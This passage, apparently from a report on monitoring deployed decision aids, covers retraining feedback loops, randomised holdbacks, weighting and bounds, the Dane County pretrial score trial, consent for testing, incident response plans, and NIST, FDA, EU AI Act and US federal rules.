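| Treated everybody | Treats high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Treated nobody | Treats patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Treated everybody | Treats patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |

Radiotherapy is an example of the last row, and a sepsis warning is closest to the first. The results hold for a simple setting where patients differ in one yes-or-no feature and the patient mix stays the same. Most hospitals treated some patients before they had a model, and a faulty data feed can also lower the AUC, so the table is a reason to investigate but is not conclusive.

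### Retraining on altered outcomes

If a team retrains a model on outcomes that the model's advice has changed, the new model learns the combined effect of the illness and the old model's advice. Influenza vaccination is the simplest example in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020). A high estimated risk leads many people to get vaccinated, few of them fall ill, and a new estimate based on that year makes the vaccine look unnecessary.

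Suppose a group of patients has a 50% risk of sepsis without early treatment and 10% with it, and doctors treat anyone with a predicted risk above 30%. The first model predicts 50%, so doctors treat the group and 10% fall ill. A second model trained on these patients predicts 10%, so doctors stop treating the group and 50% fall ill. A third model trained on the untreated patients predicts 50% again. Liley and colleagues prove that repeated retraining can make predictions alternate like this indefinitely.

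It can also settle at a point where the model's score matches the risk that remains after the treatment it prompts. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) uses the same two risks but assumes that doctors match the strength of treatment to the score. The score might then settle at about 30%. It would look perfectly calibrated, because 30% of these patients would fall ill, but they would be getting weaker treatment than a 50% risk calls for.

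The size of the damage depends on how much the tool changes outcomes. *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023) reports a simulation based on 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. At a threshold that caught 90% of deaths, a model that predicts deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged) after one retraining. The researchers had to assume how often doctors would follow the advice and how well the treatment would work.

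A study of a tool in real use suggests a smaller effect. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, followed 100 consecutive alerts from CHARTwatch, which predicts when patients on the wards of a Toronto hospital will deteriorate. They simulated retraining with values based on what they had seen. Each retraining lowered the AUC by less than 2%, though the losses added up over time. One reason for the small loss is that the alerts seldom changed the outcome, so a more effective tool would contaminate its own data more. The simulation closest to the hospital's experience assumed that an alert saved the patient 10% of the time.

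Colacci and colleagues found that it may help to exclude from the training data flagged patients who had no event, since the alert may have led to treatment that prevented one. But this also removes false alarms. Suppose that of 100 flagged patients, 40 deteriorate, 10 are saved by treatment, and 50 were never in danger. The true risk without treatment is 50%. If the team removes the 60 patients who had no event, only patients who deteriorated remain, and the model learns a risk of 100%.

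### A randomised holdback

The most reliable remedy is to run the tool in shadow mode for a holdback group, scoring these patients without showing doctors its warnings. If 98 of 100 flagged patients in the holdback group go into shock, compared with 40 of 100 flagged patients whose doctors saw the warning, the tool's precision is about 98% and its warnings prevent about 58 cases per 100 flagged patients. The holdback group shows the risk under usual care, because doctors still treat the patients they recognise as ill without the tool.

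Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues point out that patients who received a score but no treatment can't substitute for a holdback, because their doctors had reasons not to treat them. Choosing the holdback at random avoids this bias, as long as contamination from the tool doesn't change how doctors treat those patients.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also calculated how large a holdback should be if the aim is to retrain a model. Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin can make less likely. For a population with 400,000 pregnancies in five years, the best size was about 10,000, or 2.6%. A smaller holdback would produce a worse model for everyone else, and a larger one would leave more women without the score. The figure is only illustrative because part of the calculation used artificial data.

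The best holdback size grows roughly with the square root of the population, so smaller populations need to hold back a larger share. A region with 4,000 pregnancies would need to hold back about 1,000 of them, or a quarter, which few hospitals would accept. Small hospitals would do better to share a holdback.

A team may first want to know whether its advice affects outcomes at all. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes assigning predictions at random before a model goes into use and comparing the outcomes. By the paper's formula, detecting a difference between 50% and 40% takes about 190 cases per group, but that many cases give only an even chance of detecting it. For an 80% chance, the rule of thumb used earlier gives about 400. Random predictions would also be dangerous if doctors acted on them. A holdback avoids this danger because it hides real warnings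 but never shows invented ones.

### Shadow mode before and after launch

Before launch, shadow mode is the cleanest test of accuracy, because the tool cannot yet affect the outcomes used to judge it.

Shadow mode is less reliable for testing a replacement once the original tool is in use. Suppose the new version flags the same 100 patients as the old one. The old version's warnings have already led doctors to save 60 of them, so the new version seems to be right only 40% of the time. A worse version that missed those 60 patients would appear to make fewer false alarms. Comparing the old and new versions within the holdback avoids this problem. A related problem can occur between different tools. In the intensive care simulation, a model for predicting deaths lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when researchers built it after a kidney injury model had come into use.

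### Weighting the untreated patients

If there is no holdback, an analyst can use the flagged patients whom doctors left untreated, after correcting for how doctors chose them. *Inverse probability weighting* counts each untreated patient as one divided by the probability that such a patient goes untreated. Suppose a tool flags 100 severe and 100 milder cases:

| Flagged patients | Untreated | Untreated who fall ill | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted cases |
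|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 severe | 20 | 16 | 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 | 100 | 80 |
| 100 milder | 50 | 20 | 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 | 100 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 36 | | 200 | 120 |

Of the 70 untreated patients, 36 fell ill, which gives an unweighted precision estimate of 51%. Weighting restores the severe patients to their proper share and raises the estimate to 60% (120 out of 200).

The method works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose doctors first treated the severe patients who looked worst, without recording how they looked, and only 12 of the 20 untreated ones fell ill. The weighted precision would be 50%, and nothing in the data would reveal the error. The method also fails if doctors treat every patient of some kind, because no untreated patient can then represent them. If they treat 99%, each untreated patient stands in for 100 patients,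 and the result depends heavily on chance.

The probabilities also change over time. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) uses the example of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. As clinicians come to trust the model, they follow up more closely with the patients it flags, so the analyst has to keep re-estimating the weights.

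*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) describes a method that avoids weights by tracking only untreated patients and comparing them with others who have the same predicted risk. The method is valid only if the way doctors choose whom to treat meets certain conditions. For example, if doctors pick out the sickest patients in March just as they did in January, the distortion is the same in both months, and a change in the tool's accuracy will still be visible.

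### Bounds

An analyst who cannot randomise and does not trust the weights can still calculate the best and worst cases. In the court example, 140 of the 700 released defendants committed a crime, and anywhere from none to all of the 300 in jail might have done so if released. If the court had released everyone, between 14% and 44% would therefore have offended. The range is wide, but it rules out a score that predicts an average risk of 50%.

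A plausible assumption can narrow the range. If the jailed defendants would have been at least as likely to offend as the released ones, of whom 20% did, the range is 20% to 44%. The analyst should report both ranges, so that readers who doubt the assumption can use the wider one.

### When withholding a warning is unacceptable

A hospital should not randomly hide a warning if research has established its benefit and missing it could kill someone, as with an alert that a patient is allergic to the drug a nurse is about to give. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that in some settings nobody may go without the score, and that everyone must then use a less accurate one. They consider a holdback easier to justify for conditions such as tooth decay, where the usual care is often adequate. They argue for holdbacks in general because errors would otherwise spread to the whole population. That is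 a good reason for the population as a whole, but it does little for a patient who is harmed in the holdback, so patients should be placed in one only when the tool's benefit for them is uncertain.

As a compromise, a hospital could show every warning above a 60% risk and randomise only those between 25% and 35%, where its doctors disagree about whether a warning is worthwhile. It would learn the tool's accuracy in that band but would have to rely on weights or bounds above it. The software could also reveal a hidden warning if the patient's condition worsens. The analyst should still count that patient in the holdback group, which makes the tool's measured benefit smaller but keeps the comparison fair.

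### Randomising the score in Dane County

The Dane County trial randomised whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, because no court could randomly jail people to test a risk score's accuracy. A computer calculated the assessment for every case from mid-2017 to 2019. It scores the risks of missing a court date and of committing a new crime from 1 to 6, and gives a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A fixed formula turns these into a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond, which is release without a deposit.

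Ben-Michael and colleagues define a wrong decision by what the defendant would do on a signature bond. Giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a new crime is an error, and so is imposing cash bail on someone who would not have committed one. The court can observe the first kind of error but never the second.

Random assignment makes it possible to compare the two groups anyway. These are the counts for the 1,891 first arrests, from Ben-Michael and colleagues:

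| | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

Apart from chance, the share of defendants who would commit no crime on a signature bond is the same in both groups. Each of these people got either a signature bond, which was right, or cash bail, which was wrong. So

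change in wrong cash bail = −(change in right signature bonds)

The share of cases in which the judge correctly chose a signature bond was 0.7 points higher with the score, so the share in which the judge wrongly chose cash bail must have been 0.7 points lower. The share in which a person on a signature bond committed a crime was 1.1 points lower. The judge's overall error rate was therefore about 1.7 points lower with the score, although nobody knows the total number of errors in either group.

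This difference could easily be due to chance. A simple calculation from the counts gives a 95% interval from about 9 points fewer errors to 6 points more. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who adjusted for the defendants' characteristics, also found no significant improvement. They call their estimates relatively precise, but the raw interval includes both a useful improvement and harm.

### The score without the judge

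The score never decided a case by itself, so the researchers could only put bounds on how its accuracy would compare with the judge's. The two can differ in accuracy only in cases where they disagree. In the group without the score, the judge gave a signature bond to 195 people for whom the formula recommended cash bail, and the court can see how they behaved. The judge also imposed cash bail on 89 people for whom the formula recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows how they would have behaved on one.

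Suppose 60 of the 195 committed a new crime. Following the score would have corrected 60 errors and created 135, a net increase of 75. The 89 unknown cases could add or remove up to 89 errors, so the score would have made between 14 fewer and 164 more errors than the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range by also using the other group, in which the judge gave some similar defendants a signature bond. Their method needs no further assumptions and can evaluate any algorithm whose decisions the analyst can compute for each case.

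The score alone would have imposed significantly more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. The difference in crimes by people on a signature bond was generally not significant. Whether the judge or the score did better overall therefore depends on how bad each kind of error is. The judge was clearly better if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one new crime after a signature bond. Below that ratio the result was ambiguous, and the score was not clearly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

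The researchers also gave the language model Llama 3 the facts the score is based on and asked it to decide each case. It too would have imposed far more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. They tested only one prompt and a 2024 model, so newer models may do better. They also looked for the cases in which the judge should see the score. The best rule showed it only for defendants with high scores and the violence flag, and reduced errors by about one percentage point.

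### Objections to this definition of error

The definition considers only what a defendant would do on a signature bond, not what the same person would do under cash bail. In the trial, 110 of the 481 defendants with cash bail committed a new crime, since some people pay the deposit and go free. If such a person would also have offended on a signature bond, the framework counts cash bail as the right decision even though it did not prevent a new crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that considering both outcomes generally requires stronger assumptions.

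The recorded outcome is also imperfect. The researchers treat a new arrest as a new crime, but people in heavily policed areas are more likely to be arrested for the same behaviour. The framework corrects for outcomes that nobody could observe, but not for this uneven recording by the police.

The comparison also assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision, which would be false if the judge told them about the score. Another assumption is that there is no contamination between cases. Using only first arrests makes this more plausible but cannot guarantee it.

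The results are interim and cover about 40% of the trial's cases, so Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of the method, not as the final analysis. But the results fit the wider evidence. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of AI in criminal courts, found that such tools have changed judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions only slightly, if at all.

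## Who may run these tests, and who must act on the results?

A randomised test gives some patients, defendants or customers a different version of an AI decision aid, or no aid at all, often without their knowledge. In American hospitals, whether patients must consent depends largely on whether the test is research or quality improvement.

### Research or quality improvement?

According to the National Academy of Medicine (2015), quality improvement needs neither patient consent nor approval from an institutional review board, the American name for a research ethics committee. The board oversees research and decides whether patients must consent to it. Quality improvement and research also follow different privacy rules.

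A randomised test can fall into either category. NYU Langone Health discussed its programme of quick randomised tests with its review board before the first one began. Horwitz, Kuznetsova and Jones (2019), in *Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid-Cycle, Randomized Testing*, give the board's reasons for treating the tests as quality improvement:

- The people who run the tests work in patient care and aim to improve it at their own institution.
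- The hospital promptly adopts changes that work.
- The tests involve minimal risk.
- The lessons probably reflect NYU Langone's own workflow and may not carry over to other hospitals.
- The tests aim to increase the use of recommended care.

The arrangement saves time on every new test. Austrian and colleagues, who tested the influenza and tobacco alerts under it, write that teams can typically certify their own projects as quality improvement without board review.

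The influenza alert meets the last condition because vaccination is recommended care. An AI model that comments on diagnoses may not, because nobody has established that following its comments is good practice. A wrong comment could also harm a patient, so the risk is not clearly minimal. Horwitz and colleagues exclude tests of whether a treatment is safe or effective, because they think those questions need a clinical trial. Under these rules, a hospital could probably randomise the wording of a sepsis warning, but not the first use of an untested sepsis model.

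Self-certification also removes an outside check. Horwitz and colleagues reported that a new tobacco message had significantly raised prescriptions, but the later multilevel analysis of acceptance rates found no significant difference between the messages. An ethics committee might have missed this too. However, the team publicly registers each protocol before a test, which makes it harder to switch to a more flattering metric afterwards.

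Penda Health treated the 2025 rollout of AI Consult as quality improvement and the study of its results as research. The study needed approval from the ethics committee of AMREF Health Africa, a licence from Kenya's science commission, and the agreement of the health ministry, the Digital Health Agency and Nairobi County. The researchers used only the records of patients who had agreed to Penda's general consent form, which covers follow-up calls and research on data without identifiers. Patients could withdraw until 15 days after the study ended.

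The committee required no further consent because patients received the care they would have received in the rollout anyway and the researchers used routine data. Clinicians gave separate written consent for a survey about the software, since Penda does not normally run such surveys.

Patients had therefore agreed to the use of their records, but nobody had asked them about the random assignment of their clinicians. The researchers left out of the analysis the eligible visits in which the patient had not agreed to the form, about 22% of the total, but these patients still saw clinicians from the same two groups.

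The bioethicist Nancy Kass proposes, in the National Academies' summary, that ethical oversight should depend on the moral concerns an activity raises, whether or not it meets the legal definition of research. By that standard, randomising the wording of a vaccine alert would need little review, while launching an untested diagnostic model across a hospital would need much more.

### Should patients and staff know about a test?

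NYU Langone lets neither patients nor clinicians opt out of its tests. Horwitz and colleagues argue that opting out is mostly impractical when a change affects a whole system, and that quality improvement does not ethically require an opt-out. But they were looking for ways to tell patients and staff that the hospital runs such tests.

One reason to tell people about a test is that they have an interest in knowing that chance decides which version they get. Another is that a nurse who knows about a test is more likely to report an odd screen instead of assuming it is meant to look that way. Telling people which group they are in could change their behaviour, but a general notice avoids most of this problem. Airport screeners know that some of the weapons they see are projections, and the method still works because they don't know which. A company that plants false flags among its proctors'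 cases could tell the proctors that it sometimes does this.

Hospitals that don't test a change usually launch it for everyone, and they rarely ask for consent to that either. In one year, NYU Langone showed doctors millions of alerts, made about 19,000 calls to discharged patients and sent thousands of reminder letters. These and similar programmes cost more than a million dollars, and the hospital did not really know whether any of them worked until the tests began.

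Suppose a new version of a decision aid raises the share of patients who come to harm from 2% to 3%. If a hospital launches it for 10,000 patients, 100 more of them will be harmed, and without a control group the hospital may attribute the increase to a bad season. If the hospital instead gives the new version to 5,000 patients and keeps another 5,000 on the old one, 50 more will be harmed, and the test is large enough to detect the difference.

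This argument is weaker if the hospital would otherwise have changed nothing, because the test then exposes 5,000 people to a risk they would not have faced. Withholding an existing service could instead deprive patients of help they would have received. NYU Langone therefore prefers to randomise services it cannot offer to everyone. Its community health workers were reaching only 7% of eligible patients, so choosing patients at random did not change how many got help.

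The public may see a test as worse than an untested launch. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, surveyed 5,873 people in 16 studies. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to prevent infections from tubes inserted into large veins. The director prints a safety checklist on doctors' badges, hangs it on the wall, or randomly assigns patients to one of the two methods and then adopts the better one. People mostly accepted either method for all patients but rated the test worse.

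People with scientific training objected just as strongly. The objection persisted when participants had no reason to prefer one option, and when chance determined treatment in every scenario. Lack of consent cannot by itself explain it, since the director did not ask for consent in the other scenarios either. One explanation is that people assume experts already know what works, so a test looks like a gamble with patients.

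Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020), in *Critical Condition*, found no such aversion in six studies of experiments by companies. People rated an experiment no worse than the less popular of the policies it compared, so it is unclear how common the objection is. If misplaced faith in experts is part of the cause, a hospital's notice should explain that nobody yet knows which version is better.

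### A plan for when something goes wrong

Consent determines who may run a test, but someone must also act on the results. Rao and colleagues report that one participant at workshops held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) complained that it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) calls the wider problem an "accountability vacuum". Laws exist, but hospitals, suppliers and regulators do not always divide up the work of monitoring and correcting a tool, or carry it out. Agyei's cases include the Epic Sepsis Model. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes an American Medical Association brief that assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and health organisations.

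*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that a hospital name a clinical owner for each tool and have an oversight committee with members from medicine, data science, patient safety, privacy and law. The supplier may deliver updates, but the hospital remains responsible for approving the tool and should keep its own record of the version in use.

Marcus Schabacker, who heads the American patient safety organisation ECRI, urges hospitals to settle in advance who has the authority to intervene. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) separates three powers: overriding the tool in a single case, suspending it across a unit, and declaring it safe to use again. A plan for a sepsis alert might assign them like this:

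| Event | Who decides | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A warning looks wrong | Treating doctor | Overrides it and reports the case |
| The daily number of warnings leaves its usual range | Software team on duty | Checks the data feed the same day |
| The error monitor raises an alarm | Clinical owner | Has experts review recent cases within two days, and may put the tool into shadow mode |
| A patient comes to serious harm and the advice may have contributed | Senior doctor on duty | Pauses the tool at once and informs the owner and the supplier |
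| The team has repaired the fault | Oversight committee | Approves the return after the fixed test cases and a week in shadow mode |

Pausing the tool should be easier than restarting it, because a needless pause leaves users without the tool for a few days, while a hasty restart can repeat the harm. The people who repaired the fault should not approve the restart on their own, because they are the most likely to believe the repair worked.

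Waiting for a decision to pause a tool can allow more errors than waiting for the alarm. The CUSUM chart described earlier monitors 100 cases a day with an alarm threshold of 10,000. If the error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the chart takes about 450 cases to raise an alarm, which allows about 23 additional errors. If only a committee that meets once a month can pause the tool, the average wait of 15 days allows another 75.

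Pausing the tool at every alarm would also be practical at this threshold. The chart raises at most four false alarms a year, so if each pause lasts three days, false alarms would keep the tool off for at most 12 days a year. At a threshold of 100, a false alarm could occur every day, so an alarm should lead only to a check.

The hospital also has to know how to work without the tool. For a sepsis alert, nurses might go back to scoring every patient's vital signs by hand once a shift. The screen should show clearly that the alert is off. Staff who have relied on the tool for years may be slow at the old method, so the hospital should practise the switch. These drills also show whether the night shift knows whom to call.

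For high-risk uses, *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends having a rollback plan ready before the tool goes live. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) suggests deciding in advance which events lead to recalibration, suspension, revalidation or retirement, and includes repeated overrides among the things to monitor. The plan should include retirement because a tool that repeatedly needs repair takes up expert time that the hospital could use for better tools.

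### How many hospitals have such a plan?

Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, reports a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies described a formal way for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch. Yesil concludes that human oversight ends once the software goes live.

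The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. Yesil doesn't give the review's title or authors, so readers cannot check how it selected the 12 studies. A paper about building a tool may also leave out what the hospital did later. Even if the 12 were a random sample with complete descriptions, finding none with formal oversight would be consistent with up to about a fifth of all deployments having it.

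A larger survey is more encouraging. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample of US hospitals in which 58.1% monitored their AI after launch in 2024, although most of these did not check continuously for drift. Both findings could be true, since a data team can monitor a tool without giving clinicians any formal role. Duke Health in North Carolina, for example, builds evaluation, oversight and monitoring into its daily operations, according to Duke-Margolis (2026).

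### NIST's six kinds of monitoring

Hospitals that want to start monitoring will find little official guidance on how to do it. In the March 2026 report *NIST AI 800-4*, Rao and colleagues sorted monitoring into six categories, drawing on three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and on 87 papers. The last column gives an example of each category for a sepsis alert.

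| Category | NIST's question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of sepsis cases it catches |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service? | Warnings that arrive late or not at all |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | Wrong warnings that doctors follow |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Tampering with the model or its inputs |
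| Compliance | Does it adhere to rules and directives? | Logs that the hospital must keep |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Effects across all the hospitals that use it |

The report's main contribution is a list of gaps, not a procedure for hospitals to follow. Rao and colleagues describe best practices, validated methods and even common terminology as "nascent". Participants said it was often unclear what to measure, and asked for thresholds that would trigger a review. They also warned that users tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Human factors came up more often in the workshops than in the literature, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected them.

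Some obstacles are organisational. Companies have little incentive to report incidents, and detailed logs may expose private information. One participant said months can pass before an organisation approves even a study that is exempt from the rules on human research. The report deals mainly with generative AI, so a hospital that uses an ordinary risk score can apply its categories but will find less in it about methods.

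### The FDA and ECRI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that legally counts as a medical device, but it seldom has evidence of how that software affects patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the agency had cleared by 5 December 2025. Only 34 had a link to a registered prospective trial, and three had been tested on patient outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

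On 18 November 2026, Schabacker said that ECRI had received an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use. The aim is to measure a device's performance over time where clinicians use it, and ECRI is looking for American hospitals to take part. According to Health Data Management, he gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names, and the details come only from his remarks. He also said that ECRI's network for reporting problems with medical devices now also covers AI and has begun to receive reports.

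A reporting network can quickly reveal a dangerous fault at one hospital, but only if somebody notices it, and the Boston malfunctions suggest that staff rarely notice a missing alert. Regular measurement could catch such faults if hospitals agree on a common definition of each outcome.

The FDA's rules on planned model changes are more settled. Since a 2022 change in the law, a manufacturer can ask the agency to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The agency finalised its guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024.

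Such a plan gets the update procedure approved in advance, much as Rosenthal and colleagues propose for dynamic deployment. Good records make the procedure easier to check. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes hospital software that logs each model version, its inputs and outputs, and the clinician's response. A clinician who rates an output negatively gets a short questionnaire asking why. The platform also produces versioned labels and fixed criteria for updates, which match what the FDA asks for in its guidance.

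The plan covers only the manufacturer's own changes. If a hospital buys a new scanner or lowers a threshold, it has to do its own checks.

Many decision aids are not legally medical devices. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), an opinion essay in The Regulatory Review, argues against eliminating a US disclosure rule that covers predictive tools supplied with certified records software, including tools outside the FDA's authority. The rule's nine categories of information include external validation, maintenance and the update schedule. The essay proposes keeping these disclosures as one layer of continuous monitoring, since hospitals need a supplier's update schedule to know when to test again.

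### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties for systems it classes as high-risk, but most of these duties do not apply yet. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026. National Law Review gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment, education and law enforcement. The date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028.

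The Act divides the work between providers, who develop a system, and deployers, who use it:

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| During use | Collects and analyses data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime | Follows the instructions, monitors the system, and gives trained people the authority to oversee it |
| When something goes wrong | Corrects or withdraws the system and reports serious incidents to the authorities | Suspends use if the system may present a risk, and informs the provider and the authorities |

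A hospital needs a response plan that gives somebody on duty the power to suspend a tool without delay. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends that providers and deployers settle in the purchase contract who monitors what. It suggests tracking how often doctors override the software, along with its false alarms and missed cases. The provider usually needs the hospital's data to see these, and the hospital needs the provider to retrain the model.

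The Act also requires deployers of many stand-alone high-risk systems to tell the people affected that the system helps make decisions about them. When a provider tests a high-risk system in real conditions before it reaches the market, participants must generally give informed consent. This consent rule may not apply to a comparison of two versions of a tool already on the market.

These duties do not require an A/B test or a holdback, so a provider could probably meet its monitoring duty with accuracy figures that the tool's own advice has distorted.

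### US federal agencies

US federal agencies already have to monitor some of their AI. Memorandum M-25-21 (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. These practices include tests before use, an impact assessment, monitoring for adverse effects and training for staff. Agencies also need a plan to stop using a high-impact system that performs inadequately. The memorandum applies to veterans' hospitals but not to private organisations such as NYU Langone.

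Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt these practices or stop using the AI. FedScoop, a news site about government technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had met the requirements. Others were still working on them, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline.

Some agencies had reclassified their uses of AI. This may be justified, but it can also let an agency avoid the monitoring duty by arguing that staff only consult the output and do not base their decisions on it. The agency could test that claim by hiding the output in a random sample of cases. If staff then decide differently much of the time, the output is influencing their decisions.
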